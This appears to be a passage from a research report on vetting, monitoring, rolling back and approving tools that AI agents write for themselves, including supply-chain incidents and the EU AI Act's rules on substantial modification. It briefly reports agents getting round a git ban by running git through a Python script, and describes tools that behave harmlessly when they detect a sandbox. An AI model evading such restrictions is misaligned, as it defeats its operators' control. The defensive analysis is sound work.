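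Inspection comes next. Li and colleagues recommend checking the publisher's identity, the origin of the code, its declared permissions and whether anyone has revoked an earlier approval before an extension gains any authority. Yang, Zheng and colleagues argue that different risks need different methods. Fixed rules work well for known flaws in known versions, while a language model is better when the check depends on what the code means. Inspection catches impostors, crude malware and many known flaws, but it often misses disguised code. It would also pass a sound anonymising tool that becomes unsafe only when someone uses it on medical data.

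The converter then runs in a sandbox containing fake access keys and personal records. A tester can set the sandbox's clock a year ahead to expose simple date triggers, and can give the converter archives with paths that point outside the destination folder. This trial catches code that steals whatever it finds, and bugs that the tester thought to look for. It misses code that is triggered by one particular value or that behaves harmlessly when it detects the sandbox.

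If nothing goes wrong, one team can start using the converter on copies of real survey files, still without a network connection. Real files contain oddities that testers don't think of, so this stage often reveals ordinary bugs. But it covers only survey files, and an attacker can wait until it ends.

The converter must then pass a gate that the agent can't edit before it joins the permanent toolset. The approval should cover one exact hash and one use, such as reading survey files without network access. A new version, a wider permission or a new type of data sends the converter back to quarantine. This prevents the careless reuse on payroll records. But if every earlier stage missed a backdoor, the gate will probably miss it too.

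Monitoring continues after promotion and compares what the converter does with the behavior approved at the gate. It should alert the operator the first time the converter tries to open a network connection, even if the sandbox blocks the attempt. Such an alert can catch a delayed trigger when it takes effect. It won't reveal a misplaced decimal point, so somebody also has to compare some of the spreadsheets with the original files.

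The stages protect less than one might expect from having several, because they are likely to miss some of the same harmful tools. An attacker who hides malicious code from a reviewer will probably also make the tool behave normally during a trial.

### What rollback has to find

If an approved converter turns out to be harmful, other repairs may be harder than deleting it. The malicious TanStack packages collected access keys from developers' machines and tried to republish other packages that those developers maintained. The attack eventually reached more than 170 packages. Borecraft (2026), a minor source, reports that the malicious code also changed project settings for Claude Code and the editor VS Code, so that opening the project ran the code again even after the package was deleted.

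An operator has to look for several kinds of remains, and each requires a record made in advance:

| What may remain | Record needed to find it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Copies and rewritten versions in other tools | What the agent had in view when it wrote each tool | Remove or re-examine each tool |
| Memories, settings and stored instructions | Which program or task wrote each entry | Restore the earlier text |
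| Converted files | Which version of the tool made each file | Convert the originals again |
| Approvals of other code | Which components took part in each decision | Repeat the review |
| Trained weights | Which data went into each training run | Restore weights from before the run and retrain without the affected data |
| Stolen access keys | Which keys the tool could read | Cancel and replace them |

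These records link each item to everything it influenced. SkillFortify can follow such links between skills that declare dependencies on one another. But a tool that the agent rewrote from an example declares no such dependency, so only a record of the model's context can link it to the example. As in the *EVOMAL* experiment, that record will also link the example to many clean tools.

Restoring a model's earlier weights is technically simple if the operator has kept copies. A model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so thirty daily copies need about 420 gigabytes. If the operator has also recorded the training data, the model can relearn most of what it loses when an earlier copy is restored.

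The records are useful only if they go back far enough and the attacker could not alter them. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*, the attack reached the company on 11 May, and outside investigators began work on 1 June. Using the company's logs, they found no evidence of tampering in the production code that users receive. If the company had kept logs for only two weeks, the investigators would have had none from the day of the attack.

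### Who should approve changes

Human approval slows all of this down. Vyskočil and colleagues argue that agents are useful largely because they can work alone for long periods, running code, reading the errors and trying again. If a person has to confirm every command, most of that advantage disappears, and they expect most developers to end up clicking "allow all". They don't think a list of forbidden commands solves the problem either. Agents have reportedly got around a ban on the version-control program git by running it from a Python script.

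A second AI system could approve the changes much faster, but Vyskočil and colleagues object that if an attacker can trick one agent, two may be no safer. Automatic approval moves trust to another program without removing the need for it. The same thing happens with build systems. According to SLSA, projects on GitHub can reach level 3 by using a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so they must trust whoever controls that workflow. That can still be an improvement, since one workflow is easier to protect than thousands.

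As a compromise, Terok has a person review the finished result instead of every step. Vyskočil and colleagues admit that this is still a burden and that a deliberately hidden change is hard to spot. They also cite a study of more than 33,000 code changes submitted by agents, which found that proper review took more human effort, especially for security.

Reviewing every change can easily be too much work for one person. If an agent proposes 40 changes a day and careful review takes 15 minutes each, the reviewer needs ten hours. If a person reviews only the changes that require new permissions, and one in ten do, the reviewer needs one hour. Li and colleagues favour this kind of risk-based approval, with people deciding on irreversible or especially sensitive actions, but they consider it an unsolved problem to do this without overwhelming the reviewers.

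It seems better to sort changes by what the code can reach than by how suspicious it looks. An automatic gate can reasonably approve a spreadsheet converter that has no network access and can write to only one folder, because a mistake would mostly just produce some bad spreadsheets. A person should review any change to the scaffold or to the gate itself, even if every scanner passes it. Because tools that are safe separately can be dangerous together, the gate also has to check the whole set each time it adds one.

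### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

Regulators face a related problem, because an assessment of an AI system may no longer apply after the system changes. The EU AI Act addresses this for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Their providers must carry out a *conformity assessment*, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, such a change will require a new assessment. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

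Suppose a system that ranks applicants adopts a new CV converter, a change the provider had not planned. If the converter works correctly, the change is probably not substantial, because it affects neither the system's compliance nor its purpose. If the converter garbles accented names and some applicants rank lower as a result, the system may no longer meet the accuracy requirements, and the change could be substantial. The operator may not know which case applies until the converter has been in use.

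The text of the Act doesn't settle whether a change counts as determined in advance if the provider planned only the procedure for making it. For example, the provider might document that the system may adopt any converter that passes certain tests and runs without a network connection, but never have seen the converter the system chose. The case for counting such a change is stronger if the procedure has narrow, fixed limits than if it is a general permission to adopt useful code, because an assessor can work out much of what the limited procedure might lead to.

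Bhardwaj suggests that lockfiles and component lists could help providers comply with Article 17, which requires a quality-management system. They would be useful evidence because that system must include procedures for managing modifications. But a component list shows only that a converter was added, not whether the provider had planned for it. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system can take on the provider's duties. If an agent adopts the converter without asking anyone, the provider and the company using the system could each argue that the other was responsible for the change.
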